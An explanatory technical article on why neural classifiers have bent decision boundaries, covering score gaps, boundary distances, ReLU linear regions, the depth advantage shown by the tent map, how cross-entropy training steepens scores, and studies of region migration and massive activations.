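# Non-linear decision boundaries in neural classifiers and why their failures are hard to predict

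## Decision boundaries, margins and failure points

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label e-mails as spam or not spam. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes receive equal scores, so the predicted class changes when an input crosses it. In a neural network, training determines the boundary by adjusting numerical weights over many examples. The boundary is usually non-linear, meaning that no single flat surface describes it. A network may do very well on a test set and still misclassify inputs that nobody tried. To estimate how often that will happen, engineers have to reason about a surface in a space that often has thousands of dimensions, and they can probe that surface only by running the network.

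### Scores, gaps and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes a vector x of n numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and returns c numbers called logits, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) applies softmax to the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, which gives probabilities of roughly 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. Softmax preserves the ranking of the logits, so it never changes the predicted class. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The top two logits here differ by 2.0, so the most probable class is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second, and adding the same number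 to all six logits would leave every probability unchanged. A language model is also a classifier in this sense. Its classes are tokens (words and pieces of words), and it computes one logit for each token that could come next.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the logit of i minus the logit of j is zero. With more than two classes, crossing this boundary changes the prediction only where i and j have the two highest logits. The score gap F(x) is therefore the logit of the predicted class minus the next-highest logit, 2.0 in the example above, and it is zero exactly on the decision boundary. For two classes, it is easier to subtract in a fixed order, so that F is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and the gap is the absolute value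 of F.

The gradient of F at x, written ∇F(x), is the vector of rates at which F changes with each input coordinate. This is the gradient used to study decision boundaries, while training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights.

### One formula for every label change

A linear classifier with two classes has F(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The boundary w·x + b = 0 is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane, their flat equivalent, in more. The gradient of F is w at every point.

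How far is an input from this boundary? Adding a step r to the input changes F by w·r. To reach the boundary the step must cancel the present score, so w·r = −(w·x + b). The product w·r can never exceed ||w|| times ||r|| in size, where the double bars denote length, and it attains that limit only when r points along w or directly against it. Any step that reaches the boundary is therefore at least

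|w·x + b| / ||w||

long, and a step of exactly this length exists. This is the boundary distance, the length of the smallest change to an input that reaches the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the step itself as −F(x)w/||w||². Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input (3, 4). The score is 20, the length of w is 5, and so the distance is 4. The step is (−2.4, −3.2), which lands on (0.6, 0.8), where the score is indeed zero.

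With several classes, a separate hyperplane divides the predicted class from each of the others. The distance to each hyperplane is again the gap in logits divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, and the smallest of these distances is the distance to the decision boundary. The region that receives a given label is a convex polyhedron, which has flat faces and no dents. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest. A class whose logit is 2 below the highest, with a weight difference of length 1, lies at distance 2, while one whose logit is 3 below, with a weight difference of length 3, lies at distance 1.

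Much of the literature uses "margin" for both the score gap and the distance to the boundary, which invites confusion because one can change without the other. For example, doubling w and b doubles every score gap but doesn't move the boundary.

For a linear classifier, F(x + r) = F(x) + w·r holds for every input x and every step r, however large. Anyone who knows w and b can therefore predict which changes will flip the label without testing them. This kind of prediction is no longer possible when the boundary isn't flat.

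### Why one line is not enough

Exclusive-or is the smallest problem that a linear classifier cannot solve. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single linear unit cannot compute it. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all four conditions.

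Stacking further linear units on top does not help. As Jurafsky and Martin show, a linear function of a linear function is again linear, so the whole stack collapses into one layer with different weights. Something non-linear has to sit in between, and the usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Two of these are enough for exclusive-or. The network, which Jurafsky and Martin take from an earlier textbook, computes

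h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

(The output unit applies a ReLU of its own, which changes nothing on these four inputs.)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps both inputs that should yield 1 to the same point, h = (1, 0), and a single straight line in the new coordinates separates them from the other two inputs.

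Suppose the cut-off is one half, so that F = y − ½, and the inputs can take any real value, not only 0 and 1. In the original coordinates, the boundary then consists of two parallel lines, x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, with class 1 in the strip between them. At the point (0.5, 0.4), F is 0.4 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the linear formula correctly places the nearest boundary about 0.28 away, in the direction of smaller inputs. But the same formula implies that raising the inputs only moves the point further into class 1. At (1, 1) it gives F = 1.5, while the true value is −0.5, because the second hidden unit switches on along the way and reverses the slope. At (−0.1, −0.1), both hidden units output zero and the gradient vanishes, so the formula divides by zero even though the boundary is only about half a unit away.

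For a non-linear classifier, |F(x)| / ||∇F(x)|| is a local estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, accurate only while the gradient stays nearly constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this estimate in DeepFool, a search that treats the classifier as linear at the current point, takes the step given by the formula, and repeats with a new gradient until the label changes. They note that the search is greedy and may miss the shortest path. The shortest path must meet the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) finds that DeepFool's steps do not. The distance found by such a search is an upper bound on the true distance.

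Designers accept that failures are harder to predict because the extra flexibility improves accuracy. *Neural Networks*, a set of university lecture slides (Weichert, 2026), reports a single untuned comparison in which logistic regression, whose boundaries are linear, reached 92.55% accuracy on the test set and a neural network reached 97.92%. One run is weak evidence for the size of the gain, but the exclusive-or example would lead one to expect a gain.

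### Jumps, steep scores and bends

People who call neural networks "non-linear" and therefore unpredictable often run three separate properties together.

A classifier chooses the label with the largest score, so the label changes abruptly at a decision boundary even when the scores vary smoothly. Simple linear classifiers do this too. The abrupt change matters most when other software acts on the label alone. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB found that Uber's test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and changed her classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and other, but never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change, the system discarded her tracking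 history, and it never predicted her path correctly. The NTSB attributed the missing pedestrian label to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. It gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone.

Steepness is a property of the scores and can change without moving the boundary. In the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4), an input 0.04 from the boundary on the positive side has F = 0.2. Softmax gives the winning class a probability of 0.55, which a user would rightly read as a toss-up. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary where it was, but raises F to 2 and the probability to 0.88. A steep score thus removes the warning that a probability near 0.5 would have given, and training tends to produce steep scores for reasons unrelated to bends in the boundary.

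The third property, the bend, concerns where the boundary runs. The exclusive-or network shows the mildest kind, with two flat pieces that no single linear formula covers. Networks with more layers join large numbers of such pieces at angles. Bends can occur without steepness. Dividing every score in the exclusive-or network by a hundred brings all its probabilities close to one half but leaves the two lines where they were. Of the three properties, only the bend prevents a measurement at one input from determining what happens at another. With a linear classifier, the jump and the steepness can both be computed in advance.

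### When a boundary is in the wrong place

A failure point is an input that the classifier labels incorrectly. Crossing a decision boundary is not in itself a failure, because a useful classifier must change its label between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. With two classes, the failure points lie between the learned boundary and the boundary that correct labels would trace. Researchers can measure the learned boundary in the network, but to locate the correct one they need an outside standard, such as a human judgement of what a picture shows or whether a piece of text is harmful.

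An input far from the learned boundary can still be misclassified. Suppose an engineer uses a linear unit for ordinary "or", which outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above zero, on the exclusive-or task. It classifies every input correctly except (1, 1), which has the highest score of the four and lies farthest from the boundary, at a distance of 1.41 against 0.71 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Something similar happens in real networks. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reproduces images that people cannot recognise as anything but that deep networks assign to a class with at least 99.6% confidence. By the softmax formula, every rival class trails by at least 5.5 in logits. This gap alone does not determine the distance to the boundary, which also depends on how steeply the gap changes with the input, but a check that flagged only low-confidence outputs would have missed these images.

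The failure region is the set of all inputs on which the system gives a wrong or harmful output. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls in that region, so it depends on the distribution as well as the region. If the four exclusive-or inputs are equally common, the "or" unit fails a quarter of the time. If (1, 1) occurs once in a million cases, the unit's failure probability is one in a million, although its boundary and failure region are unchanged. A language model adds a second source of chance, because it usually draws its output at random from the softmax probabilities. A single fixed input then also has a failure probability, which is the share of sampled outputs that are wrong or harmful.

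An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show a photograph that a network labels "whale" and, after a change too faint to notice, "turtle". They formally define the perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label, regardless of which label is correct. If the network was right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the true class, the distance to the decision boundary is also the distance to the nearest failure. But when the network was wrong about the original, the smallest change that alters the label may well correct the error.

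Adversarial training adds such examples, with their correct labels, to the training data so that small changes no longer alter the prediction. Paiton and colleagues say researchers widely regard it as the state-of-the-art defence. It targets inputs close to the training inputs, so it does not address unrecognisable images that resemble none of them, even when the network labels those images confidently.

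## How layers of simple units produce a bent boundary

For any given input, each ReLU in a network is either on and outputs its weighted sum, or off and outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so as long as no unit switches, the whole network computes a single linear formula, however many layers it has.

In the exclusive-or network, the first hidden unit is on when x₁ + x₂ is above 0, and the second is on when it is above 1. The second unit is never on alone, so only three of the four on/off patterns occur. Each pattern corresponds to a linear region, a part of input space where the network computes one fixed linear formula. The output y is 0 when x₁ + x₂ is below 0, x₁ + x₂ when the sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ when it is above 1. The boundary has two straight pieces, one in the middle region and one in the upper region.

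These two pieces are parallel because the hidden units switch along parallel lines. A bend appears when units switch in different directions, as in F = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1:

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for F | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | none |
| off | on | x₂ − 1 | horizontal, x₂ = 1 |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | diagonal, x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| on | off | x₁ − 1 | vertical, x₁ = 1 |

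The boundary comes in from the left along x₂ = 1, turns 45 degrees at (0, 1), follows the diagonal to (1, 0), and turns another 45 degrees to run straight down. A unit switches on or off at each corner. The pieces join without a gap because ReLU is continuous.

For most non-linear functions, a linear formula is only approximate near a point. Sattelberg (2026) notes in *Local Linearity of ReLU Neural Networks* that for a ReLU network the formula is exact across a small flat-sided region around the input. The estimate |F(x)| / ||∇F(x)|| therefore gives the true distance to the boundary whenever every point within that distance of the input lies in the same linear region.

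The inputs to a second-layer unit follow different formulas in different first-layer regions, so the unit's switching surface is flat inside each region and can bend only where it crosses the switching surface of an earlier unit. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that this holds in every later layer, apart from exceptional choices of weights. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an example in which three first-layer units cut the plane into 7 regions. A single second-layer unit then switches along a ring of six straight segments, which splits six of those regions in two, making 13 regions in total.

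The score F is one more weighted sum, computed from the last hidden layer, so the decision boundary follows the same rule as the switching surfaces. It has at most one flat piece in each region with a fixed on/off pattern. Most of the literature counts these regions, which gives an upper limit on the number of pieces. Many regions contain no piece, so *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) argues for counting the boundary pieces themselves when the task is classification.

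### How many regions a network can have

Suppose one layer of m units divides a space of n dimensions. Each unit contributes one hyperplane. A new hyperplane adds one region for every existing region it passes through, and that number equals the number of parts into which the older hyperplanes cut the new one. Since the new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, the maximum count R obeys R(m, n) = R(m − 1, n) + R(m − 1, n − 1). The solution is

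R(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, as in Gaines and Bi's example. The layer reaches this maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that there are no coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point. If m is no larger than n, the sum is 2ᵐ and every on/off pattern occurs somewhere. If m is much larger than n, the sum grows roughly as mⁿ/n!, which is only a polynomial in m.

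Depth changes the rate of growth. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that with n inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, each at least n, the maximum number of linear regions is at least

⌊n₁/n⌋ⁿ × ⌊n₂/n⌋ⁿ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n⌋ⁿ × R(n_L, n),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The proof works by folding. The function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) lays all four quadrants of the plane on top of one another, so whatever the next layer computes on the one remaining quadrant appears four times in the original plane. A layer with p units per input can fold each coordinate p times, which produces pⁿ copies. The next layer folds the result again, and the numbers of copies multiply. With two inputs, the comparison looks like this:

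| Hidden units | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|
| one layer of 20 | 211 |
| two layers of 10 | at least 1,400 |
| one layer of 50 | 1,276 |
| five layers of 10 | at least 21,875,000 |

A ReLU network with N units can have at most 2ᴺ regions, because there are only that many on/off patterns. The figures in the table apply to the weights that produce the most regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the regions of a given network is computationally intractable in general, even with one hidden layer.

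### A network whose label changes 1,024 times

The tent map is a folding small enough to work through by hand. On the interval from 0 to 1, it is

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Up to x = ½, only the first unit is on and T(x) = 2x. Beyond that, both units are on and T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph of T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Like x, T(x) lies between 0 and 1, so a second copy of the same two units can take it as input.

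As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output covers the interval from 0 to 1 once, so the second copy traces its whole triangle. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first copy's output goes back through the interval, and the second copy traces the triangle again. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces and their steepness, so k copies produce 2ᵏ straight pieces, each of width 1/2ᵏ and slope 2ᵏ or −2ᵏ. Every piece runs between 0 and 1, so it crosses ½ exactly once.

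Let the classifier assign class 1 when the output is at least ½. With k = 10, the classifier has ten layers of two units each, and its label changes 1,024 times between 0 and 1. An input of 0.3 passes through the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, and ends at 0.8, in class 1. An input of 0.3005 ends at 0.288, in class 0. The ten layers have multiplied the difference of 0.0005 between the inputs by 1,024.

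Suppose an engineer tests this network at 513 evenly spaced points, 0, 1/512, 2/512 and so on up to 1. The first nine copies send each point to either 0 or 1, and the tenth sends both of those to 0, so all 513 tests return class 0 with the same score. A network that outputs zero everywhere would produce identical results, yet this one assigns half the interval to class 1. A different grid could reveal both labels, but any stretch longer than 1/1,024 contains both, so two tests further apart than that cannot settle the label of a point between them.

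Testing randomly chosen inputs would still quickly show that about half of all inputs belong to class 1, although not which half. The gradient also helps, but only locally. At x = 0.3, the score gap is 0.3 and the slope is −1,024, so the linear formula correctly places the nearest boundary at about 0.30029, but it does not locate the other 1,023 crossings.

A single layer would need at least 1,023 units to do what these 20 do, because m units divide a line into at most m + 1 pieces. Telgarsky (2015) used the tent map to prove a general version of this result in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. For each k, there are 2ᵏ labelled points on the interval that a deep network of this kind classifies perfectly, while a shallow network gets at least a sixth of them wrong unless its number of units grows exponentially with k.

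### How many regions trained networks have

Nobody trains a network to be a tent map, and ordinary training is unlikely to find one by accident because the construction is delicate. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants of such a network in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, and most of its linear pieces disappeared. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives a case that one can check by hand. If each copy computes aT with a no larger than ½, the next copy receives only numbers up to ½, where T doubles its input, so it adds no fold. Composing L copies gives a(2a)^{L−1}T, a single triangle. With a = 0.4 and ten copies, the triangle is 0.054 high, so it never reaches ½ and the label never changes.

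Highly complex networks are fragile, but a random draw of weights still has a non-zero, though possibly tiny, chance of producing one. This is because, as Montúfar and colleagues point out, every linear region has some volume and so survives a small enough change in the weights.

Hanin and Rolnick worked out the average number of regions along a line through input space. A unit creates a new border each time its weighted sum crosses zero along the line. Crossing zero many times requires either very large gradients or a carefully chosen constant, and random starting weights rarely produce either. Each unit therefore adds roughly the same number of borders, whichever layer it is in, and the average number of regions along the line grows in proportion to the number of units. When they trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the number of regions stayed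 within a small factor of the number of units throughout training.

In n dimensions, the corresponding average number of regions for N units is about Nⁿ/n!, regardless of depth. Three layers of 32 units with two inputs therefore average about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. A single layer of 96 units can have 4,657, so depth does not increase the number of regions on average. By Montúfar and colleagues' bound, the same three-layer network would have more than 34 million with the right weights. Hanin and Rolnick also trained this network to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help, but the number of regions rose by no more than a small constant factor.

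Newer measurements support the gap but show that the count is less stable than this suggests. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted every region inside a square for networks of the same shape, again with random labels. The networks started with about 1,151 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, those trained on 500 points had 4,229 on average, and those trained on 10,000 points had 41. The networks trained on 10,000 points had failed to form a useful boundary, so their low count did not indicate successful training. Qi and colleagues also trained three-layer networks to reproduce simple zigzag functions of one variable. In theory, a function with 16 straight pieces requires at least 5 units. The smallest network that learned it had 144, and no network of up to 192 units learned one with 24 pieces.

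This evidence makes it look very unlikely that a trained classifier would change its label a thousand times along a short line. It gives less reason to trust tests at scattered points. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem concerns an average over random weights and assumes limits on the gradients, which they say need not hold during training. They also suspect, but have not proved, that depth increases the variation between networks even where it does not change the average.

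The counts are also small only along lines and planes. With fewer units than inputs, the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ, the maximum possible. With 10,000 units and 784 inputs, Nⁿ/n! exceeds 10^1,200. Gaines and Bi prove that a region borders on at most 2n others on average, whatever the width and depth, but for a 784-pixel image that allows 1,568 neighbours, each with its own formula. An input doesn't have to move far to reach one. On MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick found an average distance to the nearest region border of between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, which for 192 units is between 0.002 and 0.008. Most of these borders are not decision boundaries, and the formula may change only slightly across them. But beyond the distance to the nearest border, a gradient measured at the original input no longer guarantees how the output will change.

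### Smooth units and attention

Some networks replace ReLU with smooth units such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. These have no sharp switching point, so the linear regions disappear and the boundary curves gradually where a ReLU network's would have corners. The boundary can still be complex. For example, the smooth function 4x(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, and composing it k times gives 2ᵏ crossings of the level ½. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) cites its use in earlier work on sigmoid networks and notes that a slight change to the factor 4 can completely alter the function's behaviour. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later theorem by Telgarsky that extends the advantage of depth beyond ReLU to a broad family of units defined by polynomials.

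Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different tokens, are not piecewise linear. They multiply quantities computed from the input together and apply a softmax, so the output is not linear in the input even when every unit's on/off state stays the same. Researchers can still count how many units switch near a given input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) did so for several such models in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, by following a small neighbourhood of each data point through the layers. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, about 12 switching surfaces, where a unit turns on or off, cut the neighbourhood. Setting the four largest internal activations to zero raised this to 43, and the share of predictions that survived a deliberate attack fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations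 changed little. However, zeroing the largest four also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so general damage to the model may explain part of the effect.

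## How training steepens the transition between classes

The number of linear regions does not determine how fast the scores change from one side of a boundary to the other. That depends largely on the loss, the number that training reduces. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, and with F positive when the correct class leads, the cross-entropy on one example is

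log(1 + e^(−F)).

The loss is 0.69 when the gap F is 0, 0.13 at F = 2, 0.0067 at F = 5 and 0.000045 at F = 10. The network classifies the last three examples correctly, but the loss keeps falling as F grows and never reaches zero.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by any factor above one enlarges every score gap without moving the boundary, and so lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it keeps enlarging the gaps. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, its weights grow without limit and the loss tends to zero.

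The growth is slow. Suppose an example has gap m when the weights have scale 1, and training changes only the scale s, so the gap becomes F = sm. For large gaps the loss is about e^(−sm), and gradient descent increases s at the rate m·e^(−sm). Starting from s = 0, this gives s = log(1 + m²t)/m after training time t, and a loss of roughly 1/(m²t). Training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the gap. The 2017 paper reports the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The training loss fell roughly as 1/t, and the length of the last layer's weight vector grew logarithmically.

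In practice, the logits stop growing for reasons that have little to do with the task. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−F) rounds to exactly 1 once F exceeds about 16.6, so the computed loss is zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this Softmax Collapse. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) corrected the calculation and found that a balance between two training settings still limits the logits after the network has memorised its data. One is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the other is ε, a small constant in the training algorithm Adam. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking gradients do not slow it much until they approach ε. A score gap of 15 may therefore depend as much on the choice of ε as on how clear the picture is.

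### The width of the transition

Suppose a straight path crosses the boundary between two classes at t = 0, and F = gt along it, where g is the change in score gap per unit distance. The probability of class 1 is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−gt)), which rearranges to log(p/(1 − p)) = gt. At p = 0.9 the left side is log 9 ≈ 2.2, and at p = 0.1 it is −2.2. The zone in which the probability rises from 10% to 90% therefore has width

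2 log 9 / g ≈ 4.4/g.

The zone is 4.4 units wide when g = 1 and 0.044 units wide when g = 100. For a 784-pixel digit with brightness values between 0 and 1, a step of length 4.4 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by 40 of the 255 grey levels. A step of 0.044 changes each pixel by less than half a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. If a tester checks 1,000 evenly spaced points on a path of length 10 with the boundary in the middle, about 440 fall inside the zone when g = 1 and about 4 when g = 100.

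If an input lies at distance d from the boundary and has score gap F, the gap's average slope along the shortest path to the boundary is F/d. For a gap of 10 at distance 1, the average slope is 10, and if the slope is constant, the transition zone is 0.44 wide. The network can also concentrate most of the rise near the boundary, which narrows the zone and leaves the rest of the path almost flat. The layers below the last one have to produce this shape, because larger weights in the last layer steepen the score everywhere by the same factor.

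### Where trained networks put the slope

One way to look for such a concentration is to measure how much the hidden layers stretch the input space. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each hidden activation changes with each input coordinate. Then √det(JᵀJ) is the factor by which a tiny patch of input space grows when the network maps it to hidden activations. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed this factor before, during and after training. Their paper, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, first circulated in 2023 as *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*.

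In an infinitely wide layer with random weights, the magnification provably depends only on the length of the input vector, not on the classes. But after small networks were trained to separate points on either side of a sine curve, the magnification peaked along the curve. Another experiment blended pairs of photographs pixel by pixel and fed the blends to a 34-layer network with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Magnification was low near the original photographs, high where the predicted class changed, and highest where several boundaries met. This contrast increased from the first block of layers to the last. Magnification was also high near boundaries that the network had put in the wrong place, but not between three correctly classified images of the same class.

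This is indirect evidence about g, because the magnification factor combines stretching in all directions, while g depends only on stretching in the direction that separates the two classes. The blends are also unrealistic images on thin slices of a 3,072-dimensional space. In a partial check on digits, average magnification was higher at ambiguous digits from an image generator than at clean test digits. The paper leaves open whether magnification improves accuracy on new data and notes that it could make a network too sensitive to small changes.

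In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measured both the slope and the position of the borders between linear regions. Their measure, local complexity, counts the switching surfaces near an input x, and Fahradyan and colleagues later borrowed it. To compute it, they place points around x, usually at distance 0.005 on each side along 25 random perpendicular directions, and count the units that are on at some of these points and off at others. A low count means x is well inside a large region where the network computes almost a single formula.

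Local complexity around the data typically fell at the start of training, rose until the network fitted its training examples, and then fell again. During the last phase it also fell around randomly chosen points, so the borders between linear regions had to be gathering somewhere else. An exact computation of the borders on a flat slice through three training digits showed them crowded around the decision boundary, where the slope was also steepest. This movement of borders toward the decision boundary is called region migration.

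Robustness to adversarial attack improved during the same phase. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 digits, accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, long after the network had fitted its training data. A larger network on CIFAR-10 took about 200,000 steps before its accuracy on adversarial examples almost matched its ordinary accuracy. Small changes to a typical input had little effect because the steep part of the score had moved away from such inputs.

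Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, largely prevented this. It recentres each unit's weighted sum using the average over a batch of examples, which tends to place the sum near zero, where a ReLU switches. When Humayun and colleagues added it to their CIFAR-10 networks, the late gain in robustness disappeared or came much later. They have no theory of why migration starts so late, and they observed it only with the Adam algorithm. The flat interior is common in their experiments, but other trained classifiers may not have one.

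### Massive activations as a possible cause

Fahradyan and colleagues attribute region migration to massive activations, a few internal values that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The largest reached about 15,000 in an image classifier and about 6,000 in the small Shakespeare model. These values usually appear in early layers and persist because of residual connections, which carry earlier layers' outputs forward by adding each new output to a running vector called the residual stream. Without residual connections, the massive activations faded from layer to layer.

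The proposed mechanism uses the distance formula for a flat surface. A unit with weights w and constant b switches at distance |w·x + b|/||w|| from the activation vector x. If one coordinate x_k is very large and w gives it enough weight, w·x is large too, and x lies far from the switching surface. The proof needs two assumptions for some number η between 0 and 1. The rest of x must be shorter than η|x_k|, and each unit's weight on coordinate k must satisfy |w_k| > η||w₋ₖ||, where w₋ₖ is the unit's weight vector with coordinate k set to zero. Then x is more than δ away from every switching surface in the layer if, for every unit,

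|x_k| > (δ||w|| + |b|) / (|w_k| − η||w₋ₖ||).

For a unit with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and with the massive activation in the first coordinate, setting η = 0.1 and δ = 10 gives a bound of 55/2.6 ≈ 21.2. If the activation is larger than this, the unit's switching surface is at least 10 away.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy in a wide layer. If a unit gives equal weight to coordinate k and 784 others, the vector of those 784 weights has length 28|w_k|, so η must be below 1/28, and the massive activation must be more than 28 times as long as the rest of the vector. A unit that gives no weight to coordinate k always violates the assumption. To cover a whole network, the theorem multiplies δ by (1 + α)^(l−1) at layer l, where α is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. With α = 1, the multiplier at the twelfth layer is 2,048.

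The theorem covers fully connected networks with residual connections but no attention or normalisation. This omission matters because normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length before the next block. A massive activation can still dominate the vector's direction, but it cannot push the vector arbitrarily far from a switching surface.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the mechanism by repeating the zeroing experiment, described earlier for the Shakespeare model, on two other models. The share of unchanged predictions includes every prediction that stayed the same under attack, whether or not it was originally correct.

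| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer (ViT Tiny) | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 48 |
| | largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62 |
| | random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47 |
| Shakespeare model | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 12 |
| | largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43 |
| | random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 12 |
| Pythia 160M (language model) | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
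| | largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

All three models changed in the predicted direction. But the comparison with random activations is a weak control, because a typical activation is orders of magnitude smaller than a massive one and zeroing it barely changes the vector. Fahradyan and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that replacing massive activations with their average value, instead of zero, leaves performance almost unchanged. Later layers seem to rely on massive activations as constants, which makes it more likely that general damage to the model explains part of the lost robustness.

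The timing is further evidence, because massive activations grew as local complexity fell and robustness rose during the training of Pythia 1.4B, a larger language model. Fahradyan and colleagues do not know what makes the activations grow. Cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because the region borders of their digit classifier migrated even though they trained it with squared error, which penalises a score for overshooting its target.

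### Stable regions in language models

A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed continuously into another prompt. To study the transition between two predictions, researchers change the model's internal activations instead. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts and recorded their activation vectors, A and B, at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's output moved from its original value.

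One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The model's top predictions for the next token were "quiet" and "a", respectively. In Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, the output barely changed at first as α increased, then changed abruptly, then stayed nearly constant up to α = 1. The difference between the two predictions' logits followed a similar curve. For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The paper concludes that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, within which small changes to the activations barely alter the output.

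Stable regions are much larger than linear regions. Hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign along a path that appeared to cross only one stable-region boundary.

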